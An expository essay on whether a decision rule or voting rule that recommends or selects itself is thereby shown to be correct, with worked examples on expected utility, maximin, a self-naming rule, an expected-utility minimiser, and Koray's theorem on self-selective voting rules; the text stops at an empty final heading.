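# Rules That Recommend Themselves: Why Self-Endorsement Does Not Show a Rule to Be Correct

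## What it means for a rule to recommend itself

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing. It sorts a set of options into permissible and impermissible ones, given what an agent believes and values. An inductive rule is a procedure for learning that takes past observations and yields an expectation about what comes next. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed many rules of both kinds. The rules disagree, so anyone who wants to use one must first choose which, and a fully general decision rule should cover that choice too. Some rules are self-recommending, meaning that a person who applies one to this choice finds that rule among the permissible options. A rule that comes out as impermissible is self-undermining. Throughout, to say that a rule "recommends" or "forbids" something means that someone who applies the rule gets that result.

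### Two medicines

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) uses a medical example. A patient has one of two illnesses, and her doctor cannot tell which. Medicine 1 would almost cure Illness 1 and do nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 would make Illness 1 worse and cure Illness 2 completely. The table shows the utility of each outcome, which is a number for how much the patient values it. Her present condition has a utility of 3.

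| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The patient's credence is 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Medicine 1 has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and Medicine 2 has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Expected-utility maximisation permits only the options with the highest expected utility, so it permits only Medicine 2. Maximin ignores probabilities and permits the option whose worst outcome is best. It permits only Medicine 1, whose worst outcome has a utility of 3, compared with 0 for Medicine 2.

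The doctor's credences depend on the rule used to derive them from evidence. Suppose the doctor's records show that 40 of the last 100 patients with these symptoms had Illness 1. One inductive rule takes the observed frequency as the credence for the next case, which gives 0.4. A more cautious rule might start from even odds and move only halfway towards the observed frequency, which gives 0.45. This reverses the ranking of the medicines, with an expected utility of 5.7 for the first and 5.5 for the second. Two people can agree about the records, the value of every outcome and maximising expected utility, and still choose different medicines because they learn from experience differently.

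### The choice between rules

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) point out in *Choosing How to Choose* that an agent can use a decision rule at two levels. She can use it to make the particular decision in front of her. She can also use it to choose how to pick in all the decisions she might face, given how likely she thinks each one is. One of their examples is an investor who leaves instructions for her stockbroker without knowing what will be on offer.

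In this second decision, the options are rules. A state of the world now specifies both which decision problem arises and the facts that determine the outcomes in that problem, such as which illness the patient has or whether a company goes bust. The agent has credences about both. A rule's utility in a state depends only on the option it picks from that problem, and equals the utility of that option in that state. Each rule is therefore a row in a table like the patient's, but with many more columns, so a decision rule that can choose among medicines can also choose among rules.

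A decision rule is self-recommending if it permits itself when applied to the choice between rules. It is strictly self-recommending if it permits only itself and rules that make the same choices. A rule that ranks options and permits those at the top is self-recommending exactly when it ranks no other rule above itself. The definition also applies to inductive rules, where the options are ways of predicting and the rule being assessed supplies the expectations about how well each will do.

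A rule that permits several options needs an extra convention, because its utility depends on which permitted option the agent takes. Pettigrew builds a tie-breaker into the description of the state. Pettigrew and colleagues instead judge picking strategies, which select exactly one option from every problem, and they match a strategy to a rule if it never selects anything the rule forbids. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) calls a rule "strongly self-recommending" if it permits every strategy that matches it. Someone who uses such a rule would be happy to let any other user of it choose for her. The convention matters because, as Pettigrew and colleagues observe, if a rule were credited with the best option it permits, the ideal rule would forbid nothing.

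### Why expected-utility maximisation passes

Expected-utility maximisation recommends itself, and the proof takes three lines. Let p(D) be the agent's credence that she will face problem D, p(w|D) her credence in state w given that she faces D, and u(a, w) the utility of option a in state w. Let E(D) be the option that expected-utility maximisation picks in D, and R(D) the option that a rival rule picks.

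1. In every problem D, Σ_w p(w|D) u(E(D), w) ≥ Σ_w p(w|D) u(R(D), w), since E(D) has the highest expected utility of any option in D.
2. Multiplying both sides by p(D) and adding up over all problems preserves the inequality: Σ_D p(D) Σ_w p(w|D) u(E(D), w) ≥ Σ_D p(D) Σ_w p(w|D) u(R(D), w).
3. The left side is now the expected utility of using E and the right side that of using R, so no rival ranks above E.

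A rule that makes the best pick in every problem also has the best average over problems. This argument follows Pettigrew's *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022). If the rival falls short of the maximum in at least one problem that has positive probability, the inequality in line 2 becomes strict. The rule is therefore strictly self-recommending, setting aside ties and problems that the agent is certain she won't face. Pettigrew and colleagues prove the same result for infinitely many possible problems, with an integral in place of the sum over D.

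A betting case from the handout makes the size of the preference visible. Verity is about to get an offer of a ticket that pays £10 if the tennis player Paolini wins her match. She doesn't know the price, and she regards every price from £0 to £10 as equally likely. Her credence in a win is p, and her utility is the money she gains. To her, a ticket at price t is worth 10p − t on average. Suppose she hands the decision to a delegate who maximises expected utility with a credence of q. The delegate buys whenever t is below 10q. Averaging 10p − t over those purchases, and counting zero for the offers the delegate turns down, gives

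10pq − 5q² = 5p² − 5(p − q)².

The first term is what Verity expects from deciding for herself. The second is what she expects to lose by delegating, and it is zero only when q = p. With a credence of 1/3, she expects about 56p per offer by deciding for herself and about 42p by delegating to someone whose credence is 1/2. Pettigrew finds the same pattern when the coming problem is equally likely to be any choice between two options in two states with utilities between 0 and 1. From the standpoint of each credence he tries, maximising expected utility with that same credence does best.

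Not every rule has a version of this short proof. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed risk-weighted expected utility, a rule for agents who care about risk. Under this rule, an option's value is its lowest possible utility plus the increases from each possible utility to the next, with each increase multiplied by a transformed probability of getting at least the higher utility. Suppose the transformation is squaring, and consider two problems from Pettigrew's 2022 post, each with two equally likely states.

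| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option a | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Problem 1, option b | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Problem 2, option c | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Problem 2, option d | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

The rule picks a in the first problem and c in the second. Suppose the agent doesn't know which problem is coming, and each is equally likely. Picking a and c yields 3, 4, 6 or 19, each with probability 1/4, and the risk-weighted value is 3 + (9/16 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 13) = 4.875. Picking b and d yields 2, 7, 8 or 9, and the value is 5.125. By its own ranking, the rule does worse than a rival that makes the opposite pick both times. The second line of the proof fails because a risk-weighted value isn't an average over problems. The weight on an outcome depends on its place in the whole order from worst to best, and pooling two problems changes that order.

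The proof for expected utility also assumes that an agent's rule influences neither the state of the world nor the problem she faces. Both sides of the inequality use the same weights p(D) and p(w|D), which would be wrong if switching from E to R changed these probabilities. Suppose a dealer keeps his poor offers for customers he recognises as expected-utility maximisers. The best of those offers is worth 5, while customers with another rule see offers from which even a clumsy pick is worth 7. Maximising is still the best way to pick from either set, but an agent who could choose her rule in advance would do better with the other one. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes with money according to how he expects the agent to choose, raises the same difficulty. Pettigrew and colleagues exclude such cases. They do allow the arrival of a problem to be evidence about the world, as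 when a seller's eagerness suggests that the shares are bad, provided that the agent updates her credences on it before she picks.

### Why judge a rule by itself

People more often argue for decision rules from intuition. A standard example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Some theorists conclude that expected-utility maximisation is too narrow, while others find the principle behind it more obviously right than the preferences. Pettigrew complains that appeals to intuition tend to end in this kind of stalemate.

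His alternative starts from the idea that decision rules are supposed to help people get what they want, whatever that is. The two camps might therefore agree to compare rules by how well they do this. The usual method is to show a series of decisions that a rule handles badly. For example, someone using maximin chooses a sure utility of 1 over a gamble worth 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. She is then offered a choice between another sure 1 and a gamble worth 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise, and she again takes the sure 1. She ends with 2, but taking both gambles would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

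Pettigrew doesn't think such cases settle much, since a tool that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. The handout includes an example in which this happens. A bookmaker sells tickets for £1 each that pay £3 if they win. With probability 1/2 he will offer one ticket on Paolini to win and then one on her to lose, a pair that guarantees a profit of £1. Otherwise he will offer two tickets on Paolini to win. The agent thinks a win as likely as a loss, and she uses Buchak's rule with cubes in place of squares, which makes her very cautious. She turns down every ticket, and so misses a certain £1 if the first pair is offered. But buying every ticket would risk a loss of £2 on the second pair, and her rule values that policy at about −0.69, against 0 for buying nothing. The first offer is the same either way, so she can't make her answer to it depend on which pair is coming.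 Every available policy of buying some tickets and refusing others is also worth less than 0. The best of these, buying everything except a second ticket on a win, is worth about −0.14. By her rule, then, buying nothing is the best policy, even though she may miss the certain £1.

The obvious way to compare decision rules is to average each rule's results over all the problems an agent might face. Expected-utility maximisation comes out best by this method, as Pettigrew notes in the 2022 post, but the comparison is circular because averaging is exactly how an expected-utility maximiser compares options. Any other way of weighing good performance in some problems against bad performance in others would also require a decision rule, and which rule to use is the question in dispute. Pettigrew therefore uses the rule under examination to evaluate both itself and its rivals. If it ranks a rival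 above itself, its defenders cannot object that it was judged by a standard they don't accept.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis compared a method that rates a competitor above itself to a consumer magazine, *Consumer Bulletin*, that rates its rival *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable. Someone who read those ratings, he wrote, "could not possibly trust *Consumer Bulletin* completely".

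Lewis's comparison concerns a rule that fails the test of recommending itself, and Pettigrew likewise holds that no self-undermining rule can be correct. But Pettigrew and colleagues state that passing the test does not make a rule adequate, since a rule that permits every option passes and is plainly wrong.

If Verity has a credence of 0.9 in a player who in fact wins one match in ten, she expects to gain £4.05 per offer, and she expects any delegate with a different credence to do worse. She expects a delegate with the accurate credence of 0.1 to gain only 85p. Over a long run of such offers, Verity will in fact lose an average of £3.15 each time, while the delegate would have gained 5p. Her ranking doesn't reflect this because the penalty in her formula, 5(p − q)², measures a delegate's distance from her own credence rather than from the player's record. For every rule, the condition for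 self-recommendation likewise depends only on the rule's own verdict.

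## Decision rules that endorse themselves and choose badly

The permissive rule allows every option in every problem. A patient who uses it may take either medicine, refuse both, or pay someone to make her worse. When she chooses between rules, she may choose any of them, including the permissive rule, so the rule recommends itself. It also meets the stronger condition in Pettigrew's handout, since it permits her to let any other user of the rule choose for her.

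How well a user of the permissive rule does depends on which options she picks. Suppose she will face one of two equally likely problems. In the first she chooses between certain utilities of 10 and 0, and in the second between certain utilities of 6 and 4. An expected-utility maximiser would average 8. The permissive rule allows her to toss a coin, which averages 5, or to take the lower payoff each time, which averages 2.

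A very lenient rule can still forbid its own use, although Pettigrew remarks that a rule which excludes little is unlikely to exclude itself. Global Dominance is a rule for agents whose confidence covers a range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, instead of a single number. It forbids an option only if some alternative's lowest expected utility over that range is above the option's highest. This seldom happens, so in most problems the agent may pick anything and her tie-breaker decides. Pettigrew calculates how she would do if every choice between two options in two states, with utilities between 0 and 1, were equally likely. Even the highest expected utility of using Global Dominance is below the lowest expected utility of maximising with a credence of 0.5, so Global Dominance forbids its own use. The permissive rule passes only because it would never forbid anything, however badly an option compared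 with the alternatives.

### Maximin and its amended version

Maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, forbids much more. In the 1950s, mathematicians and economists at the Cowles Commission in Chicago worked on it and related rules for people too uncertain to assign any probabilities.

In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew supposes that an agent will face some choice between two options in two states, with utilities from 0 to 1, and that she can't exclude any such choice. In one such choice, both options have utility 0 in the first state. If she faces that choice and the first state is actual, she gets 0 whichever rule she uses, so every rule's worst case is 0. No rival has a better worst case than maximin, so maximin permits itself.

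By the same reasoning, maximin permits adopting any of its rivals. It forbids taking a certain 0 when a certain 1 is available, yet it permits adopting a rule that takes the certain 0 every time.

Which rivals maximin permits depends on which problems the agent thinks possible. If she is sure that she will face one of the two problems with guaranteed payoffs, picking 10 in one and 6 in the other has a worst case of 6, while any other pair of picks has a worst case of 4 or 0, so maximin permits only itself and rules that make the same picks. But if she also thinks she might face a third problem, in which she could get nothing whatever she does, maximin permits all the rivals again. Because maximin ignores probabilities, this is true however improbable the third problem is.

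The proof in *Self-recommending decision theories* covers both situations. If a rival rule had a better worst case than maximin, then in the problem where maximin's worst case occurs, the rival's pick would have a better worst outcome than maximin's pick. This is impossible, because maximin always picks an option whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of any other option.

Maximin has a fault that also shows up in ordinary choices. Suppose one option is worth 0 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and another is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Maximin permits the first option because the worst outcomes are equal, even though the second option dominates it, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better. Pettigrew's amended rule, Maximin+, forbids an option if some alternative has a better worst outcome or dominates it.

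Maximin+ also recommends itself. It forbids an option if another has a better worst case or dominates it, so the proof now has to rule out both kinds of rival. No rival has a better worst case, since every rule's worst case is still 0. Suppose some rival dominated Maximin+. Then in at least one problem, the rival's pick would do better than Maximin+'s pick in some state and no worse in the others, so it would dominate that pick. But Maximin+ never picks a dominated option, so no rival dominates Maximin+.

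Even with the amendment, maximin still requires or permits many bad choices. *Self-recommending decision theories* includes the complaint that maximin requires a person to take £1 for certain instead of a 1% chance of 99p and a 99% chance of £10 trillion. Neither option dominates the other, so Maximin+ requires the same. Suppose instead that someone in a desert can have one of two free tickets, one that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £100 if it stays dry. Each ticket pays nothing at worst and neither dominates the other, so Maximin+ permits her to take the ticket on rain, even though rain is unlikely.

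Several other rules from the same period pass for similar reasons. Maximax permits the options with the highest best outcome, so it picks Medicine 2, with its possible 10, where maximin picks Medicine 1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that values an option at λ times its best outcome plus (1 − λ) times its worst, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the agent's optimism. Medicine 1 is then worth 3 + 6λ and Medicine 2 is worth 10λ, so the rule picks Medicine 1 when λ is below 0.75 and Medicine 2 when it is above. In the choice between rules, every rule has a best case of 1 and a worst case of 0, because some problems yield 1 in a given state whatever the agent picks. Every rule is therefore worth λ, and each version of Hurwicz's criterion permits itself. Pettigrew notes that the same amendment stops these rules from permitting dominated options, and that the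 amended versions also pass.

### Strict self-recommendation and the self-naming rule

A rule that permits itself may also permit many others. In Pettigrew's setting, Maximin+ also permits expected-utility maximisation, because its worst case is 0, the same as every other rule's, and no rule dominates it as long as the agent gives every state some credence. A user of Maximin+ must take Medicine 1 when she chooses between the medicines, but she may adopt a rule that selects Medicine 2.

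This suggests a harder test, strict self-recommendation, which a rule passes only if it recommends itself and no rule that makes different choices. Expected-utility maximisation passes, except for ties and problems the agent has ruled out. The permissive rule fails whenever some rival chooses differently. Maximin and Maximin+ fail whenever the agent can't rule out the problems that make every rule's worst case 0. The strict test therefore excludes all the bad rules considered so far, at least for an agent who is very unsure which problems she will face.

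It is easy to invent a rule that passes the strict test. Call it Primo, and let it consist of two instructions:

- If one of the options bears the name "Primo", take that one.
- Otherwise, take the first option on the list.

A patient who uses Primo gets whichever medicine her doctor mentions first. In the two problems with certain payoffs, she averages 8 if the higher payoff comes first and 2 if the lower one does. When she chooses between rules, Primo requires her to take the one option named "Primo" and forbids every other, so it is strictly self-recommending. It even forbids a rule called Secundo that would always give her the same medicine as Primo, because Secundo has a different name.

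The second instruction plays no part in this result, so any other rule could replace it. If "take the first option on the list" is replaced with risk-weighted expected utility, which can fail the ordinary test, the combined rule passes the strict test and still makes the same decisions about medicine and money as risk-weighted expected utility alone. Any rule can therefore be made to pass if it may include an instruction like Primo's first one.

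Pettigrew and colleagues consider a similar defense of a self-undermining rule, that it was never meant for choices between rules. They reply that the rules under discussion are supposed to be structural, meaning that their verdicts depend only on how probable the various utilities are, not on what the options are. A structural rule can't treat choices between rules differently, because each such choice has an ordinary counterpart with the same utilities and probabilities.

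Their example adds figures to the case of the investor who leaves instructions for her stockbroker. She is 11% confident that the broker will have to choose between a safe investment, worth £1 million, and a risky one. The risky one is worth £5 million unless a company goes bust, in which case it is worth nothing, and she thinks there is a one in 11 chance of that. If the broker doesn't have to choose, she will receive £1 million. Her two possible instructions therefore give her the same prospects as the two options in Allais's first choice, a certain £1 million and a lottery. A structural rule must rank the two instructions the same way as it ranks those two options.

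Primo violates this requirement. Suppose the safe investment is first on the broker's list, so Primo would lead him to choose it, while the only rival rule would lead him to choose the risky one. When the investor uses Primo to choose between the two rules, it selects itself, which secures the certain £1 million. But if the investor uses Primo to choose directly between the two lotteries, with the risky one listed first, it selects the risky one. The probabilities and utilities are the same in both choices, and only the names and the order have changed.

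### The rule that minimises expected utility

The next rule, also an invention, is structural. In every problem it permits only the options with the lowest expected utility. Suppose the patient with two possible illnesses may also refuse treatment, which keeps her utility at its present 3 whichever illness she has. The medicines have expected utilities of 5.4 and 6, so this minimising rule permits only refusal.

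The proof that minimising expected utility recommends itself is the proof for maximisation with the inequality reversed. In every problem, the minimising rule's pick has an expected utility no higher than that of any rival's pick, so the rule's average over all problems is no higher either. Since the rule favours lower expected utility, it ranks no other rule above itself.

If a rival misses the minimum in a problem with positive probability, its average is strictly higher, so the minimiser forbids it. The minimiser is therefore strictly self-recommending, with the same exceptions as the maximiser. The two results are equivalent because minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and the proof for maximisation does not assume that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

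The two problems with certain payoffs show what this amounts to. There are four ways to pick one option from each.

| Picks | Average utility | Maximiser's ranking | Minimiser's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 8 | first | last |
| 10 and 4 | 7 | second | third |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | third | second |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | last | first |

The maximiser picks 10 and 6, and the minimiser picks 0 and 4. Each ranks its own picks first and the other's last. The minimiser's average of 2 is the lowest possible on these problems, but that can't count against it in its own assessment, because it ranks the lowest average best.

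The tennis example comes out the same way. If Verity minimises expected utility, and her credence in a win for Paolini is p, she buys the ticket only when the price is above 10p, which is when she thinks it a bad buy. On average she expects to lose 5(1 − p)² per offer. Suppose she leaves the decision to another minimiser whose credence is q. She then expects a result of

−5(1 − p)² + 5(p − q)².

When Verity was a maximiser, a delegate with a different credence cost her 5(p − q)². Now that she is a minimiser, such a delegate saves her the same amount, but she ranks saving money as worse than losing it. With a credence of 1/3, she expects to lose about £2.22 per offer if she decides for herself and £2.08 if she delegates to a minimiser whose credence is 1/2, so she decides for herself. Like the maximiser, she is content to delegate only to someone with her own rule and her own credence.

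Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, mentions a similar rule and credits the idea to the philosopher Adam Elga. It tells an agent to maximise expected utility if she can bind herself to a future course of action, and to minimise it if she can't. Meacham is examining the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Elga's rule is an obvious problem for that principle, since only those agents make its absurd choices. Meacham suggests excluding it by considering only rules whose verdicts depend on the agent's credences, her utilities and the options available. This excludes Elga's rule, because those three things don't settle whether she can bind herself, but it doesn't exclude a rule that minimises expected utility in every case, which needs no other information.

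### The parity argument

The maximiser and the minimiser do equally well on the strict test, so neither one's result proves that it is correct. The argument has five steps.

1. Expected-utility maximisation and expected-utility minimisation are both structural, and both are strictly self-recommending.
2. Offered a certain 10 or a certain 0, a maximiser must take the 10 and a minimiser must take the 0.
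3. A correct rule permits exactly those options that really are permissible, so at most one of the two rules is correct.
4. If strict self-recommendation established that a rule is correct, both rules would be correct.
5. Strict self-recommendation therefore doesn't establish that a rule is correct.

The minimiser only has to pass the test for this argument to work, and nobody has to take it seriously as a guide to life. But two rules with many serious defenders can also both pass, at least on the ordinary test, and still disagree. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only the first of two boxes or take both. The second box always contains $1,000, and the first contains $1 million if a very good predictor expected her to take only that one. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the first,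 because taking it alone is excellent evidence that it contains the million. Meacham concludes that both theories are self-recommending for agents who can bind themselves in advance, provided that these agents update in the standard way and don't expect their utilities to change or their resolve to weaken. The two theories still disagree about the boxes if the prediction was made before the agent was born, because she can't influence it by binding herself.

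Supporters of causal decision theory say that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds it unsurprising that causal decision theory counts the acts it prescribes as rational and the others as irrational, and thinks this shows only that the theory is consistent. An evidential decision theorist can agree that it is consistent and still take only one box.

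Someone could reject the third step of the parity argument by holding that each rule is correct for the people who accept it. Self-recommendation might then show that a rule is correct, but only because "correct" would mean little more than "acceptable by its own standard". A patient choosing between the medicines would learn that Medicine 1 is correct for people who use maximin and Medicine 2 for people who maximise expected utility with her credences. She could have worked that out from the definitions of the rules, and she would still not know which medicine to take.

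The argument doesn't affect the other half of Pettigrew's position, that a self-undermining rule can't be correct. He argues for this by contradiction. Suppose such a rule is correct. Then whatever it forbids is impermissible, including choosing by that rule. But surely it can't be impermissible to choose by a rule whose verdicts are all correct, so the rule can't be correct after all. Pettigrew sets aside the worry that a correct rule might be too complicated to follow, because he assumes that anyone who adopts a rule always picks an option it permits.

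The same reasoning can't show whether the minimiser's rule is correct. If minimising is correct, then minimisers choose permissibly, as we would expect of people who use a correct rule, and there is no contradiction. Assuming instead that maximising is correct doesn't lead to a contradiction either. The reasoning therefore rules out neither assumption, although they can't both be true.

### Is the minimiser a decision rule at all?

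A defender of the test may object that the minimiser isn't eligible for it. Pettigrew describes a decision theory as an account of means-ends reasoning. *Expected Comparative Utility Theory* quotes a definition from the philosophers Kolodny and Brunero, on which someone is instrumentally rational "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". A patient who wants to be well, and who refuses treatment because refusing has the lowest expected utility, hasn't adopted a suitable means to her end. On this view, she isn't doing means-ends reasoning at all, rather than doing it badly.

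This objection may well be right, but it relies on a judgement about which means are suitable, namely that a guaranteed 10 serves the agent's ends better than a guaranteed 0. Self-endorsement doesn't supply that judgement, because someone who ranks means by the minimiser gets the opposite order, and gets it again when she ranks rules the same way. The objector therefore needs a standard from outside the self-endorsement test to exclude the minimiser.

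A variant of the objection appeals to the meaning of utility. If a person always takes the option with the lowest number, perhaps the numbers have been assigned in reverse, and she is really an ordinary maximiser who likes what she was supposed to dislike. This is plausible for someone who chooses only for herself, especially if her choices are the only evidence of what she values. It is much less plausible when one person chooses for another. The patient can tell her doctor how much she values each outcome, and the doctor can then apply the minimiser to her answers. She still wants to be cured, whatever rule he uses. This variant also relies on a theory of what utilities are, which is something other than self-endorsement.

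The strength of the outside standard also matters. A weak standard that forbids only dominated options excludes the minimiser, which picks no treatment even though Medicine 1 is never worse and is better if the patient has Illness 1. But the minimiser can be amended, as maximin was, to discard every dominated option and then pick the lowest expected utility among those that remain. When the amended rule is used to choose between rules, its first step leaves exactly those that never pick a dominated option in any problem. Among these, the amended minimiser itself has the lowest average, for the same reason as before. It is structural and strictly self-recommending, and it meets the weak standard. Yet given a choice between getting 100 if a fair coin lands heads and getting 1 if it lands tails, with nothing otherwise, it picks the 1.

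A stronger standard would count a means as suitable only if it has the highest expected utility. This excludes the amended minimiser, but it also excludes maximin and Hurwicz's criterion, and supporters of those rules would say that the standard assumes what was to be proved. Many standards lie between this standard and the weaker one, but choosing any of them requires deciding how far a good result in one state makes up for a bad result in another, which is the question on which the rival decision rules differed in the first place.

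## Voting rules that always choose themselves

Groups, like individuals, can choose their own rules, as they do when they vote on how to vote. In 2011 the United Kingdom held a referendum on first-past-the-post, under which the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins, and 67.9% voted to keep it. In New Zealand, 53.6% had voted to replace the same method in 1993. In *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025) cite both cases and ask whether a group would keep its voting rule if it used that rule to decide.

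### How a group votes on its rule

The economist Semih Koray worked out a precise version of this question in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000). He considers rules that take each voter's ranking of some alternatives and return a single winner. Voters care only about outcomes, so each prefers whichever rule would select the alternative she likes better, given everyone's actual rankings. If two rules would select the same alternative, she is indifferent between them, and her ballot may list them in either order.

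Each voter now ranks the rules as well as the alternatives, so the group can vote on the rules using any voting rule, including one of those being ranked. A rule is self-selective against a set of rivals if it wins when the group uses it for this second vote. If voters are indifferent between some of the rules, it only has to win under at least one way of breaking those ties.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are choosing a city for a meeting.

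| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Athens | Bern | Cairo |
| Ben | Bern | Cairo | Athens |
| Cleo | Cairo | Bern | Athens |

They are considering three rules. Ann's dictatorship always selects Ann's first choice. Plurality selects the alternative with the most first-choice votes. The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place, and selects the alternative with the most points. Ann chairs the meeting, so under plurality and Borda, ties go to the tied alternative she ranks highest.

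Ann's dictatorship selects Athens. Plurality also selects Athens, because each city has one first-choice vote and Ann breaks the tie. Borda selects Bern, which gets 4 points, against 3 for Cairo and 2 for Athens.

In the vote on rules, Ann therefore ranks Borda last. Ben and Cleo both prefer Bern to Athens, so they rank Borda first. If the group uses plurality for this vote, Borda wins by two first-choice votes to one, however the voters rank the other two rules, so plurality is not self-selective here. Ann's dictatorship is self-selective because she can rank it first, and it selects whatever she ranks first.

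Borda is also self-selective, but only because a rule needs to win under just one possible ordering. Borda gets 4 points from Ben and Cleo. If all three voters rank the dictatorship above plurality, the dictatorship also gets 4 points, and Ann breaks the tie in its favour. If Cleo ranks plurality above the dictatorship instead, the dictatorship gets only 3 points and Borda wins.

With other ballots, Borda also fails to choose itself. In an example from Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (2008), two voters rank five alternatives in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda gives 4 points for first place, 3 for second, and so on down to 0 for fifth, so b wins with 9 points and a comes second with 8. A dictatorship that always selects the first voter's favorite would choose a, which two of the three voters prefer to b. With only two options,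 Borda gives the same result as a majority vote, so a group that used Borda to choose between Borda and this dictatorship would adopt the dictatorship.

### Koray's theorem

Koray's theorem concerns rules that work for any finite number of alternatives, including three or more, and for every possible combination of strict rankings. It uses three conditions:

- A rule is unanimous if it selects any alternative that every voter ranks first.
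- A rule is neutral if it ignores the names of the alternatives. If two alternatives swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result.
- A rule is universally self-selective if it is self-selective for every combination of rankings and against every finite set of neutral rivals.

Koray proved that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects one particular voter's first choice.

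One direction is easy to show. No rule can give the dictator an outcome she likes better than her first choice, so she can always rank her own dictatorship first, perhaps tied with other rules that would select the same alternative.

The other direction depends on neutrality, which means that a rule ignores the names of the alternatives. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters whose rankings of four alternatives produce four different winners under Borda, plurality, plurality with a run-off, and any rule that selects an alternative that beats each of the others by majority vote. When these voters choose among the four rules, every rule selects itself. Each alternative is the winner under exactly one rule, so voters who rank the rules by their winners cast their original ballots with the alternatives renamed. A neutral rule must then select the rule that corresponds to its original winner, which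 is the rule itself.

Suppose that a rule selects x and that its rivals correspond to only some of the losing alternatives. The ballots for the rules then look like the original ballots with the other losers deleted. To select itself, the rule must still select x from this shorter list. A universally self-selective rule must therefore satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that removing losers never changes the winner. Koray shows that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective exactly when it meets this condition and never selects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, with three or more alternatives, only dictatorships satisfy both requirements.

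A different set of rankings shows why this result also applies to majority voting. Suppose Ann ranks the cities Athens, Bern, Cairo; Ben ranks them Bern, Cairo, Athens; and Cleo ranks them Cairo, Athens, Bern. Consider any rule that settles choices between two options by majority. If it selects Athens, Ben and Cleo both prefer Cairo, which Cleo's dictatorship would select, so they outvote Ann and the rule chooses Cleo's dictatorship over itself. If it selects Bern, a majority prefers Ann's dictatorship, and if it selects Cairo, a majority prefers Ben's.

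Koray and Slinko find that without unanimity, anti-dictatorships also pass, at least when there are three or more voters. An anti-dictatorship always selects one particular voter's last choice. That voter can rank the anti-dictatorship last, because no rule gives her a worse outcome, and it then selects itself. It passes for the same reason as the rule that minimises expected utility. Neutrality excludes rules like Primo, which select themselves by name.

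Thus only dictatorships, rules that ignore every voter but one, pass the strongest test of self-selection. The test doesn't determine who the dictator should be, since Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's dictatorships all pass and select three different cities. This is the parity argument applied to voting rules instead of decision rules.

It is doubtful that failing the test shows a voting rule to be incorrect. Pettigrew holds that a self-undermining decision rule can't be correct, and applying the same principle to voting would rule out plurality, Borda and every other unanimous and neutral rule that isn't a dictatorship. But Pettigrew's agent has one set of values and chooses a rule for all the problems she might face, whereas Koray's voters have conflicting aims and already know what each rule would select in the single decision before them. Two voters can then replace a rule just because it is about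 to give the third what she wants. When there is only one voter, unanimity already requires selecting her first choice, so the theorem adds nothing about how an individual should decide.

### Weaker demands

Koray and Slinko object that Koray's test compares a rule with rivals that no society would consider. Real referendums usually offer one alternative to the existing rule, but limiting the test in this way does not change which neutral rules pass. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that a neutral rule that passes against each rival alone also passes against every finite set of neutral rivals, so dictatorships are still the only unanimous and neutral rules that pass.

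Koray and Slinko instead limit the rivals to efficient rules, which never select an alternative when every voter prefers the same other one. When there are at least three voters, the efficient rules that pass are the dictatorships and what they call Pareto anti-dictatorships. A Pareto anti-dictatorship discards the alternatives that no efficient rule could select, then selects whichever of the rest one particular voter likes least. Koray and Slinko point out that the outcome depends on everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. Yet in their five-alternative example, the first voter's Pareto anti-dictatorship discards c and d and selects e, the last choice of two of the three voters.

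The result is more attractive if disagreements among voters are limited. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that more than half of the voters prefer to each of the others. Bern was one in the first example, and there was none in the second. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman consider only ballots with a Condorcet winner, both in the original vote and in the vote on rules. They also require the rule to be anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. The only unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that then passes is the one that selects the Condorcet winner. A majority prefers its choice to any other choice a rival rule makes, so a majority also prefers the rule. But this depends on the voters' preferences, and choosing a particular rule can't prevent those from forming a cycle.

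### Self-stable majority rules

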